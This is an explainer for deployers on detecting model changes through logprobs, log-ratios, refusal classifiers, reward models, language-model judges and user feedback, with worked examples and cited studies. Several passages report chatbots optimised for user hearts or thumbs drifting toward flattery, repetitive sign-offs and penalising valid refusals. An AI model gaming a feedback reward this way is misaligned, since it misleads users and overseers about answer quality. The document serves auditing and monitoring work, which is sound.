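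OpenAI ruled out logprobs for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model on 3 September 2026. For the rest of the family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons, so it can't return logprobs either. The three models in the second row accept a reasoning effort of `none`, which implies they can still return logprobs in that mode, but the guide doesn't confirm this. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 in November doesn't mention logprobs.

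Deployers should test which token probabilities a model returns. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tried several GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token, but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. GPT-5.4 later returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives without errors, but OpenAI will shut it down on 1 April 2027.

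Google introduced logprobs on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 and has since withdrawn them from newer models. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe requests that worked one day and returned an error the next. J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and was told that it was intended and applied to all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on 18 September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to developers who had already been using them. Google's newer Interactions API has no logprob fields, according to *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

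Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API call Claude models. The layer ignores `logprobs` and `top_logprobs` without returning an error, so a deployer that switches from an OpenAI model to Claude this way will keep getting normal answers, but the logprob column in its log will be blank. An alert for missing values would detect the gap.

Deployers that run open weights themselves don't depend on any of these decisions. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, generated logprobs for their experiments with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. If the open weights run on someone else's server, the host decides which fields to return.

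### What one model's probabilities show

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) gives an example in which a model labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." as positive, neutral or negative. The logprobs are Dong's, and the last column converts them to probabilities.

| Token | Logprob | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% |
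| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% |

Dong suggests sending an answer to a person when the top two logprobs are close, or accepting it automatically only when the model is, say, 90 per cent confident, which means a logprob above −0.105. Both rules depend on the model's calibration, which preference training can make worse. A deployer should choose the cut-off using graded answers.

The alternative tokens can also show that a model might have refused. For example, a model might begin its answer to a risky request with "Sure", at a probability of 0.62, when the next most likely token was "Sorry", at 0.31. At a temperature of 1, nearly a third of answers to the same prompt would begin with "Sorry", which the deployer couldn't learn from the text of this one answer. If a new model version lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.31 to 0.05, the deployer can detect the change from a few calls instead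 of counting refusals in hundreds of answers.

The log needs a separate field for the chosen token. As Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* notes, this token might not be the most likely candidate, and an unlikely one may not appear among the top five or 20. The log also needs the temperature. Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs as the values at a temperature of 1, so at any other setting they differ from the probabilities the software used to pick the token.

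Logprobs are harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. A model that has reasoned its way to "yes" will write "yes" with a probability close to 1, even if it would have reasoned its way to "no" in half of all runs. The logprob measures how likely the answer is given that particular reasoning, not how much the reasoning varies between runs. Running the same prompt several times would show that variation.

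A high logprob shows that the model favours a token, but finding out whether preference training is the reason requires a comparison with a model that hasn't had that training. After "The capital of France is", a base model already gives "Paris" a high probability, so later training can raise it very little. Lin and colleagues found that the base model's first choice matched the trained model's in most positions. Training can also make a token 50 times as likely and still leave its probability at only 5 per cent.

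### Scoring an answer under two models

A deployer with the weights of both the trained model and the reference model can measure the change directly:

1. Save the exact tokens that the model received and wrote, including special tokens. Converting the text back into tokens later may split it differently.
2. Feed the prompt and the finished answer to the trained model. The model generates nothing, and it can compute the probabilities of all the answer's tokens in a single pass.
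3. Do the same with the reference model.
4. Subtract the second logprob from the first at each position and store the result, the token's log-ratio.

Here is an invented example in which a model has declined a request with "Sorry, I can't help."

| Token | Trained model | Reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| , | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| I | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
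| can't | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| help | 0.80 | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| End of answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Whole answer | 0.18 | 0.006 | 3.38 |

The refusal is about 30 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, and almost 90 per cent of the log-ratio comes from the first word. The comma has the highest probability in the answer, but its log-ratio is zero because both models give it the same probability. "Can't" has a probability of 0.90, but the reference model gives it 0.75 in the same place, so training raised it only a little. Training also made the model slightly more likely to stop after one sentence instead of offering an explanation.

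Both passes should use the same software and numerical precision. Many deployers run a *quantised* model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Comparing a quantised trained model with a full-precision reference model would mix the effects of quantisation and training. To measure noise, the deployer can score a few answers twice under the same model. Any difference between the two scores is noise, so log-ratios of that size are not evidence of a training effect.

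### What a log-ratio leaves open

The result depends on which checkpoint serves as the reference. Suppose that the base model gave "Sorry" a probability of 0.001, and that supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.03 before preference training raised it to 0.60. Log-ratios add up across stages:

| From | To | Log-ratio of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | 3.40 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | 3.00 |
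| Base model | After preference training | 6.40 |

If the developer has published only the base model and the final model, the deployer can compute the total of 6.40 but not how much each training stage contributed. In this case, more than half comes from supervised fine-tuning. Similarly, if reinforcement learning on checkable tasks follows DPO and the developer hasn't published the model from between those stages, the deployer can't separate their effects.

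Even with the right checkpoints, a deployer who doesn't know β can't determine the scale of the reward. Suppose that DPO was the only training between the two checkpoints, and that a helpful answer to the same request has a log-ratio of −0.90, which is 4.28 lower than the refusal's. Multiplying this gap by β gives the difference in implicit reward, 0.43 at β = 0.1 or 0.21 at β = 0.05. The refusal ranks higher either way, but the deployer can't tell how strong the preference was.

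Log-ratios, like any implicit reward, can only be compared between answers to the same prompt. A log-ratio of 3.38 for a refusal of one prompt and 1.50 for a recipe given in answer to another does not mean that training favoured the refusal more strongly.

Logged answers come from the trained model, which tends to write what training has made more likely, so their average log-ratio is normally expected to be positive. At a temperature of 1, that average estimates the KL divergence on the deployer's prompts. It shows how much the model has changed on those prompts, but not which preference pairs caused the change.

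### Storage and computing costs

Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, averaging 500 tokens each. A token's vocabulary number and its logprob take 4 bytes each, so every alternative takes 8 bytes.

| What the log stores | Size per day |
|---|---|
| Logprob of each chosen token | 2 GB |
| The same, under both models | 4 GB |
| 20 alternatives at every position | 80 GB |
| 20 alternatives at the first 10 positions only | 1.6 GB |

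Storing every alternative takes about 29 terabytes a year, and several times more in the text format in which APIs return logprobs. Most of this data has little value, because alternatives late in an answer, such as those at position 300, are rarely needed. Trained refusals usually begin in the first few positions, so the option in the last row keeps much of the useful information at 2 per cent of the size.

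The log-ratio takes up little storage, but computing it requires running a second model, the reference model. If prompts average 1,500 tokens, the reference model would have to process 2 billion tokens a day. Processing each token takes two operations per parameter, by a common rule of thumb. An 8-billion-parameter model would therefore need about 22 hours a day on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A 70-billion-parameter model would need more than eight such GPUs running constantly.

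A sample is enough for most purposes. Scoring 1 per cent of the answers takes the 8-billion-parameter model about 13 minutes, and this can be done at night if the deployer has saved the tokens. If the log-ratios of whole answers have a standard deviation of 10, a random sample of 10,000 gives their average to within about 0.2. Rare events need a higher sampling rate. A deployer could score 20 per cent of refusals and 1 per cent of other answers, if the log records both rates. An overall average must then count each scored refusal 5 times and each other scored answer 100 times, or refusals will look far more common than they are.

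### Why the same request returns different numbers

Logprobs from an API vary even when nobody has changed the model. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and the logprob of each possible next token fluctuated around an average. Sampling can't be the reason, because the model computes logprobs before the software picks a token.

Rounding usually causes this variation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of additions inside the model. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that traced most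 of the variation on a single GPU to this effect and proposed software that avoids it. Large services also send successive requests to different GPUs, which may round differently.

These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the software picks from one run to the next, even at a temperature of zero. Everything after that token may then differ, so two different answers to the same prompt are weak evidence of a new model version.

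### Detecting a silent change with one token

Since the logprobs fluctuate around a stable average, a shift in the average suggests that something has changed. This is the basis of *logprob tracking*, the method that Chauvin and colleagues propose:

1. Send the prompt "x" several times in each of two periods, asking for one token of output and its top logprobs.
2. Average each token's logprob within each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest logprob in that list.
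3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for every token, and average those differences to get a single number, S.
4. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups, recompute S, and repeat many times. The share of shuffles with an S at least as large as the real one is the *p-value*.

In symbols, with ā for a token's average logprob in each period and n for the number of different tokens that appear:

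$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The last step is a *permutation test*. If nothing has changed, the real grouping is no different from a random one, so its S should not be unusually large. For example, a single token might have logprobs of −0.98, −1.00 and −1.02 in the first period and −1.18, −1.20 and −1.22 in the second, which gives an S of 0.20. There are 20 ways to divide six readings into two groups of three, and only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With ten readings in each period there are 184,756 ways, and if all the readings in the first period were again higher than all those in the second, the p-value would be about 0.00001.

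A one-letter prompt such as "x" can reveal a change in how a model discusses, say, medicine, because fine-tuning and quantisation typically alter all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities on unrelated prompts too. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, did only about 1 per cent better than "x".

To measure the method's sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some had received as little as one step of fine-tuning. Others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. The researchers compared logprob tracking with two existing approaches. One measures changes in the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, introduced in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), tests the text of the model's answers. The AUC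 in the table is the chance that a method scores a comparison with an altered model higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The costs are for sending each method's prompts once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The first two intervals overlap considerably, so logprob tracking may not be much more accurate than the algebra questions overall, and its lower price is a stronger reason to use it. It was also much better at detecting small changes of some kinds. When the researchers removed weights, logprob tracking reliably detected the loss of 1 in 1,024, while the algebra questions did so only when 1 in 16 were removed, and model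 equality testing only when half were.

All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. After one step on the smallest Qwen model, LoRA had moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. A provider that adjusts a model lightly with LoRA could therefore escape detection.

### What the tracking found

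Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. They compared each 24-hour window with the one before it. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They probably missed smaller changes as a result.

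They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Fireworks AI had nine changes across 14 monitored endpoints, Chutes had 11 across 71, and OpenAI had none across 19. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might assume that a published model stays the same wherever it runs. This suggests that a deployer who calls an open-weight model through a host can't treat the published weights as a record of the model that produced the answers.

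The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed any of them. When the researchers asked about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one case looks trivial, because the token names on a Chutes endpoint changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This probably reflects a superficial edit to the tokenizer.

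Logprob tracking can't distinguish retraining from a change in infrastructure. New preference training, quantisation, a system prompt added by the provider, different GPUs and an update to the serving software can all shift the logprobs. A deployer running its own server can compare hashes of the weight files from before and after the shift. If they match, something other than the weights caused it. A deployer with only API access can check the provider's changelog for that date and rerun its fixed prompts to see whether refusals, answer length or accuracy have changed. Chauvin and colleagues recommend logprob tracking as a cheap first check that prompts a fuller investigation.

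The test can also miss a change to the model. A provider could recognise the test prompt and answer it with the old model. It could also make answers shorter by raising the probability of the end token, which might not change the first token. Access can change at any time too. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which raised the price of every measurement. OpenAI's own API did not have this requirement.

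### Testing the text alone

Model equality testing does not use logprobs, so it works with models whose APIs do not return them. The deployer collects two sets of answers to the same prompts and tests whether they could have come from the same distribution. One set comes from the API today, and the other can come from the published weights, if there are any, or from the same API at an earlier date.

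For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then compares how well answers match within each set and between the sets:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

P and Q are the two distributions of answers, and MMD is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. If answers match at 20 positions on average within each set and at 17 between the sets, the result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17), or 6. Two samples from an unchanged model should give a result near 0. A permutation test like the one above, but shuffling answers, shows whether the result is larger than chance would produce.

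Gao, Liang and Guestrin used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage from its opening for up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the output) with a median *power* of 77.4 per cent, meaning that it caught the change about three times in four. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 examples, even when the model had been learning to write code. This fits the use of an unrelated prompt in logprob tracking.

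These results are better than the test's AUC of 0.670 on the altered models in the later comparison. But the two figures measure different things, and many of the later changes were much smaller, the smallest being one step of fine-tuning. Text alone seems to be enough to detect that a host is serving a compressed or different model, but a little further training could go unnoticed.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers ran the test on 31 endpoints that offered Llama models. The answers from 11 of them differed significantly from those of Meta's released weights. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A deployer who computes log-ratios from published weights but gets the answers from a host should run a test like this first. If the host's model is different, the log-ratios describe a model that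 did not write the answers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that aims to match the sensitivity of logprobs using text alone. It searches for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a low temperature, a tiny change to the model is enough to make the output clearly favour one of them. Suppose two tokens start with equal probability and an update moves their logprobs 0.3 apart. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token's share rises only from 50 to 57 per cent, which takes many samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.1, it rises to 95 per cent. On the same set of altered models, the method performed about as well as those that use logprobs and cost one-thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

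Interest in such tests now extends to relays, which resell access to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) proposes a low-cost test for customers to check whether a relay uses the model it advertises.

Border inputs depend on a low temperature, and some providers are removing the temperature setting along with logprobs. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Google deprecated the setting for its Gemini API in July 2026. Deployers of these models can still sample answers at the default settings and compare them with model equality testing. They need to start before they suspect a change, because the test requires answers from the old version, which they can't collect after the provider replaces it.

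## Scores added after the answer: classifiers, reward models and user feedback

Even without token probabilities, a deployer can score an answer after the model has written it. The score can come from a classifier, a reward model, another language model or the user, and all four make mistakes. A logged score can therefore change because of the model that wrote the answers, the scorer or the people using the product.

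| Score | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or moderation classifier | The answer, often with its prompt | A label or probability | One pass through a small model |
| Public reward model | Prompt and answer | One number with no fixed scale | One pass through a larger model |
| Language model as judge | Prompt, answer and written criteria | A label or grade, sometimes with reasons | API tokens |
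| User signals | Clicks, copies, edits, retries, follow-up messages | A few ratings and many ambiguous events | Building the interface |

### Refusal and moderation classifiers

Stop reasons don't identify trained refusals, so a deployer has to detect them from the text of the answer. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. The list matched 77.5 per cent of the labels but missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. A classifier fine-tuned to detect refusals matched 90.0 per cent of the labels, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, matched 94.0 per cent. The two human annotators agreed on 90.5 per cent of the answers, which left little room for improvement.

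Overall accuracy does not separate missed refusals from false alarms. *Sensitivity* is the share of real refusals that a detector catches, and *specificity* is the share of other answers that it does not flag. The phrase list had a sensitivity of 56.4 per cent and a specificity of 96.2 per cent. The fine-tuned classifier caught far more refusals but also raised more false alarms, with a sensitivity of 92.6 per cent and a specificity of 87.7 per cent.

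How accurately phrase matching and classifiers detect refusals depends on the answers being scored. On the XSTest prompts, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the open classifier WildGuard agreed with human consensus on 96.3 per cent of answers, and phrase matching on 90.0 per cent. The hard cases were answers that gave partial help. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025), rules flagged 24.5 per cent of a set of answers as refusals, and a fine-tuned classifier flagged 29.5 per cent. People checked 100 answers that only the classifier had flagged, and 98 were refusals. Phrase lists also flag some answers that are not refusals. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a medical answer that begins by saying sorry to hear about the user's discomfort and then offers advice.

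Phrase lists are especially risky for measuring the effect of training, because training changes the phrasing. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a phrase list found refusals in 0.4 per cent of a base model's answers to XSTest, while LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, found them in 3.2 per cent. The paper's explanation is that base models don't reliably use the stock phrases. A deployer who compares a base model with its trained version using a phrase list could mistake a change in wording for a change in willingness to answer.

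LlamaGuard-3 is a *moderation classifier*, which estimates whether text is harmful. A polite refusal and a good recipe are both harmless, so a "safe" label doesn't show whether the model answered. A log therefore needs separate fields for harm and refusal. On fine-tuned models, LlamaGuard-3 usually found fewer needless refusals than the phrase list did.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that public refusal classifiers, trained on generic data, may miss the patterns of a particular application. For example, a help desk assistant might decline a request by writing "Please raise this with your manager", which contains neither an apology nor the word "cannot".

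### A language model as judge

A judge can follow written rules for such cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to label 7,376 answers as compliance, refusal or ambiguous. Its rules count an answer as a refusal if it only deflects, or if it addresses a harmful request but leaves out the details needed to act on it. A clarifying question about a harmless but incomplete request counts as ambiguous. Under these rules, many of OpenAI's safe completions would count as refusals. The deployer should therefore log the version of the criteria and the exact judge model with every verdict.

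Cost used to limit this method. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* rejected GPT-4o as too expensive for about 20,000 answers. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If the criteria, prompt and answer total 2,000 tokens and the verdict takes 10, with no reasoning tokens, 20,000 verdicts cost about $4 and a million cost about $205. OpenAI's Decisions API, which returns typed answers from the same model, accepts up to 400 questions per request. A deployer could use one request to check whether an answer refuses, hedges or accepts a false claim.

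Judging which of two answers is better is harder than spotting a refusal. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compared seven judges with users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Even after correction for its errors, no judge estimated a model's win rate more precisely than the same number of human labels used directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so. Jiang and colleagues found that judges and reward models tracked human ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. Answers from two successive versions of one model will often be of similar quality.

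### Correcting a refusal rate

The share of answers that a detector flags mixes real refusals with false alarms. If θ is the true refusal rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the expected flagged share p is

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee and colleagues apply to language-model judges:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

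Suppose a refusal detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, and it flags 5 per cent of answers. The true refusal rate is then 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2 per cent. In 10,000 answers, about 306 of the 500 flags are real refusals and 194 are false alarms, and the detector misses another 16 refusals.

When refusals are rare, the corrected rate depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. It would be 2.2 per cent with a specificity of 97 per cent and 4.3 per cent with a specificity of 99 per cent. Lowering the sensitivity to 90 per cent would raise the corrected rate only from 3.2 to 3.4 per cent. The fine-tuned classifier above, which has a specificity of 87.7 per cent, would flag about 15 per cent of answers if the true refusal rate were 3.2 per cent.

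The deployer has to estimate both error rates from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of answers the detector scored, m₀ the number of labelled non-refusals and m₁ the number of labelled refusals. With 10,000 scored answers, 500 labelled non-refusals and 100 labelled refusals, the estimate is 3.2 per cent, give or take 1.4 percentage points. If the error rates were known exactly, the margin would be 0.5 points. Most of the variance comes from the non-refusals, and Lee and colleagues' allocation rule gives a ratio of about 12 labelled non-refusals to each labelled refusal in this case.

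Labelling 600 random answers by hand, without a classifier, would give the same margin of 1.4 points. A classifier is more useful for comparisons. If its error rates are the same in two periods, the false alarms largely cancel, and the change in the true rate is the change in the flagged share divided by s + c − 1. A rise in the flagged share from 5 to 6 per cent then means a real rise of about 1.1 points. Constant error rates are a strong assumption, because a new model version may word its refusals in ways that the classifier detects better or worse.

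### How many calls a comparison needs

Suppose a deployer wants to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 2 to 3 per cent. A test at the 5 per cent level will report a change one time in 20 when nothing has changed. For the test to catch the real rise four times in five (a power of 80 per cent), the number of calls needed in each period is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

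The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487/0.0001, or about 3,800 calls in each period. Detecting a rise from 2 to only 2.5 per cent would take about 13,800 calls in each period.

These figures assume a perfect detector. The detector in the worked example would flag 3.9 per cent of answers in the first period and 4.8 per cent in the second. Its false alarms add noise and its missed refusals shrink the difference, so the deployer needs nearly twice as many calls, about 7,500 per period. Calls from the same user or conversation tend to be alike, which increases the number needed. A deployer who tests 20 unrelated measures every week at the 5 per cent level should expect about one a week to show a significant change by chance.

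### Why a public reward model's score is not the training reward

A deployer can download a reward model and score every logged answer. Scoring takes one pass over the prompt and answer, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model would need about as much computing as a reference model of that size, for which the previous section's estimate was 22 GPU-hours per million answers. The score is not the reward used to train the language model, because a public reward model has learned from different comparisons by different raters, and its scores have their own scale and zero point.

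A model may have been trained with more than one reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training one of Meta's models with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and the chance of a heart reaction, each with its own prompts and weight.

Reward models also go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, tested a reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024. The reward model predicted 72.5 per cent of annotators' choices on static chats in the September batch but 57.2 per cent in October's. On interactive chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8 to 50.3 per cent, about the same as guessing. Since a company's own reward model can become this much less accurate in a month, an unrelated public one is a poor substitute for the original.

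Reward models often disagree. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared their rankings of items that people had also ranked by voting. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and people. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.55 means two models order about 78 per cent of pairs the same way. The rankings covered isolated items, so agreement on full answers may differ.

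*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data from a shared foundation. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged above 4, a standard deviation of about 2, which is large on the Bradley-Terry scale. Some of this variation could come from differences in the models' zero points, which would not affect how each model ranks answers.

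### Small changes of wording

Reward models can also change which answer they score higher when only the wording changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters the prompts and answers in a standard benchmark in ways that should not affect which answer is better. On maths problems, swapping the formats of the right and wrong answers could cut a model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent. Paraphrasing lowered a conventionally trained reward model's accuracy by 5.0 points on chat and 11.8 on safety. Training it to give paraphrases similar scores reduced these losses to 1.4 and 3.9 points, though its accuracy on the unaltered benchmark also fell.

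*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how confidently 26 public reward models preferred the better answer. On chat prompts, replacing words in the answers with synonyms significantly reduced confidence in 20 models, and translating the answers did so in 22. Typing errors and other noise in the prompts had less effect. This is a problem for a deployer comparing model versions, because a new version may get a different score for wording the same content differently.

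*CharacterFlywheel* found that longer conversations got systematically lower scores, so a week with more long conversations would have a lower average score even if the answers were no worse. *DARC* (2026) handles differences in scale by subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt and dividing by their standard deviation, but an ordinary log has only one answer per prompt. A deployer can instead run the old and new versions on a fixed set of prompts and record how often the new version scores higher, preferably with two or three unrelated reward models.

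### Thumbs, edits and retries

User feedback comes from the people the product is meant to serve, but few of them give ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks and about 36,000 turns, the developers gave only 0.6 per cent of turns a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han and colleagues report heart reactions on about 0.1 per cent of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Design is part of the problem. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed 32 products and identified feedback tools that were hard to find and used unclear terms.

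A low response rate would matter less if the users who responded were typical. Suppose that 90 per cent of users are satisfied, and that 1 per cent of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 3 per cent of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Then 75 per cent of the ratings are positive. If a more visible button doubles the response rate of satisfied users only, that share rises to 86 per cent, although the answers have not changed. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns that even small interface changes can alter the amount and kind of implicit feedback, so the log should record the interface version.

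User behaviour provides more data but is harder to interpret. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages. This gave a positive or negative signal on about 8 per cent of turns, and the labels matched human ones 75 per cent of the time. The model often labelled pasted error messages as anger until the researchers filtered them out. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy the answer, so the absence of a copy is not a negative rating. An edit may correct a mistake or just adapt a good draft.

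Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for rephrased requests, corrections and praise in public chat logs. In conversations they had labelled in full, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 61 per cent of what it flagged was feedback. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised models for complying with inappropriate requests.

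Users can also approve of answers that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the model's words against their own values, often with signs of regret. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so they don't show which answer users liked.

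### When the measure becomes the reward

User feedback becomes harder to use as a measure once someone trains a model on it. Han and colleagues built a reward model that predicts heart reactions. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that were not directly optimised for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. They then used the reward model to train the chatbot. In a live test, the version trained with the highest weight on hearts got 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Strong optimisation also led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model also learned to penalise valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them.

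The model was trained to earn hearts, so the rise in hearts shows that the training worked but doesn't show that the answers improved. A deployer has the same problem with thumbs ratings if the provider trains on them, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update, or if the deployer uses them to choose prompts and model versions.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes a similar failure with a reward model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored Meta's twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7 per cent of the time. On internal traffic, a second reward model scored it higher only 43.7 per cent of the time, and a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta now aims to keep such win rates below 65 per cent. It also did not train directly on predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common,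 and not to give one to clarifying questions, so the predicted ratings were higher for flattery and long answers.

### A human-labelled sample

The deployer needs to check each of these scores against answers that people have labelled. At least two people label each answer in a random sample from the log, using the same written rules and without seeing its score or model version. The sample must include answers that the detector did not flag, because those are the only ones that can reveal what it missed. The deployer should also record how often the labellers agree, since a detector that disagrees with one labeller as often as a second labeller does may have no fault to fix.

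When quality is a matter of taste, it helps to have several people label each answer. *CharacterFlywheel* tested reward models against a single annotator's choices, and training seemed to improve accuracy by at most 2.4 points. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same models improved by about 4 to 6 points. Unanimous pairs are also easier, so a deployer should report both results.

A few hundred labels can reveal a bad detector, but estimating a specificity of 98 per cent to within 1 percentage point takes about 750 non-refusals. If 3 per cent of answers are refusals, a random sample of 750 answers contains only about 22 of them. The deployer can add refusals to a fixed set of test prompts, because Lee and colleagues' correction still works when the share of refusals differs between the labelled sample and the traffic, provided that the detector's error rates are the same in both.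 A new model version, a new judge or a reworded set of criteria can change those rates, so the deployer needs fresh labels after each such change.

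## Tracing a behaviour back to preference training

A deployer can tell from logs that a model's answers have changed, but rarely whether preference training caused the change. That requires knowing how the model would have answered without the training, so the deployer needs either a checkpoint from before preference training or the provider's training records.

### Other causes of the same change

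In March and April 2026, users complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product were responsible, and that neither the API nor the model's weights had changed. LeadDev gives the dates:

| Date | What changed | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Setting |
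| 26 March | A bug repeatedly discarded the model's reasoning history during a session | Software around the model |
| 16 April | A system prompt capped text between tool calls at 25 words | System prompt |

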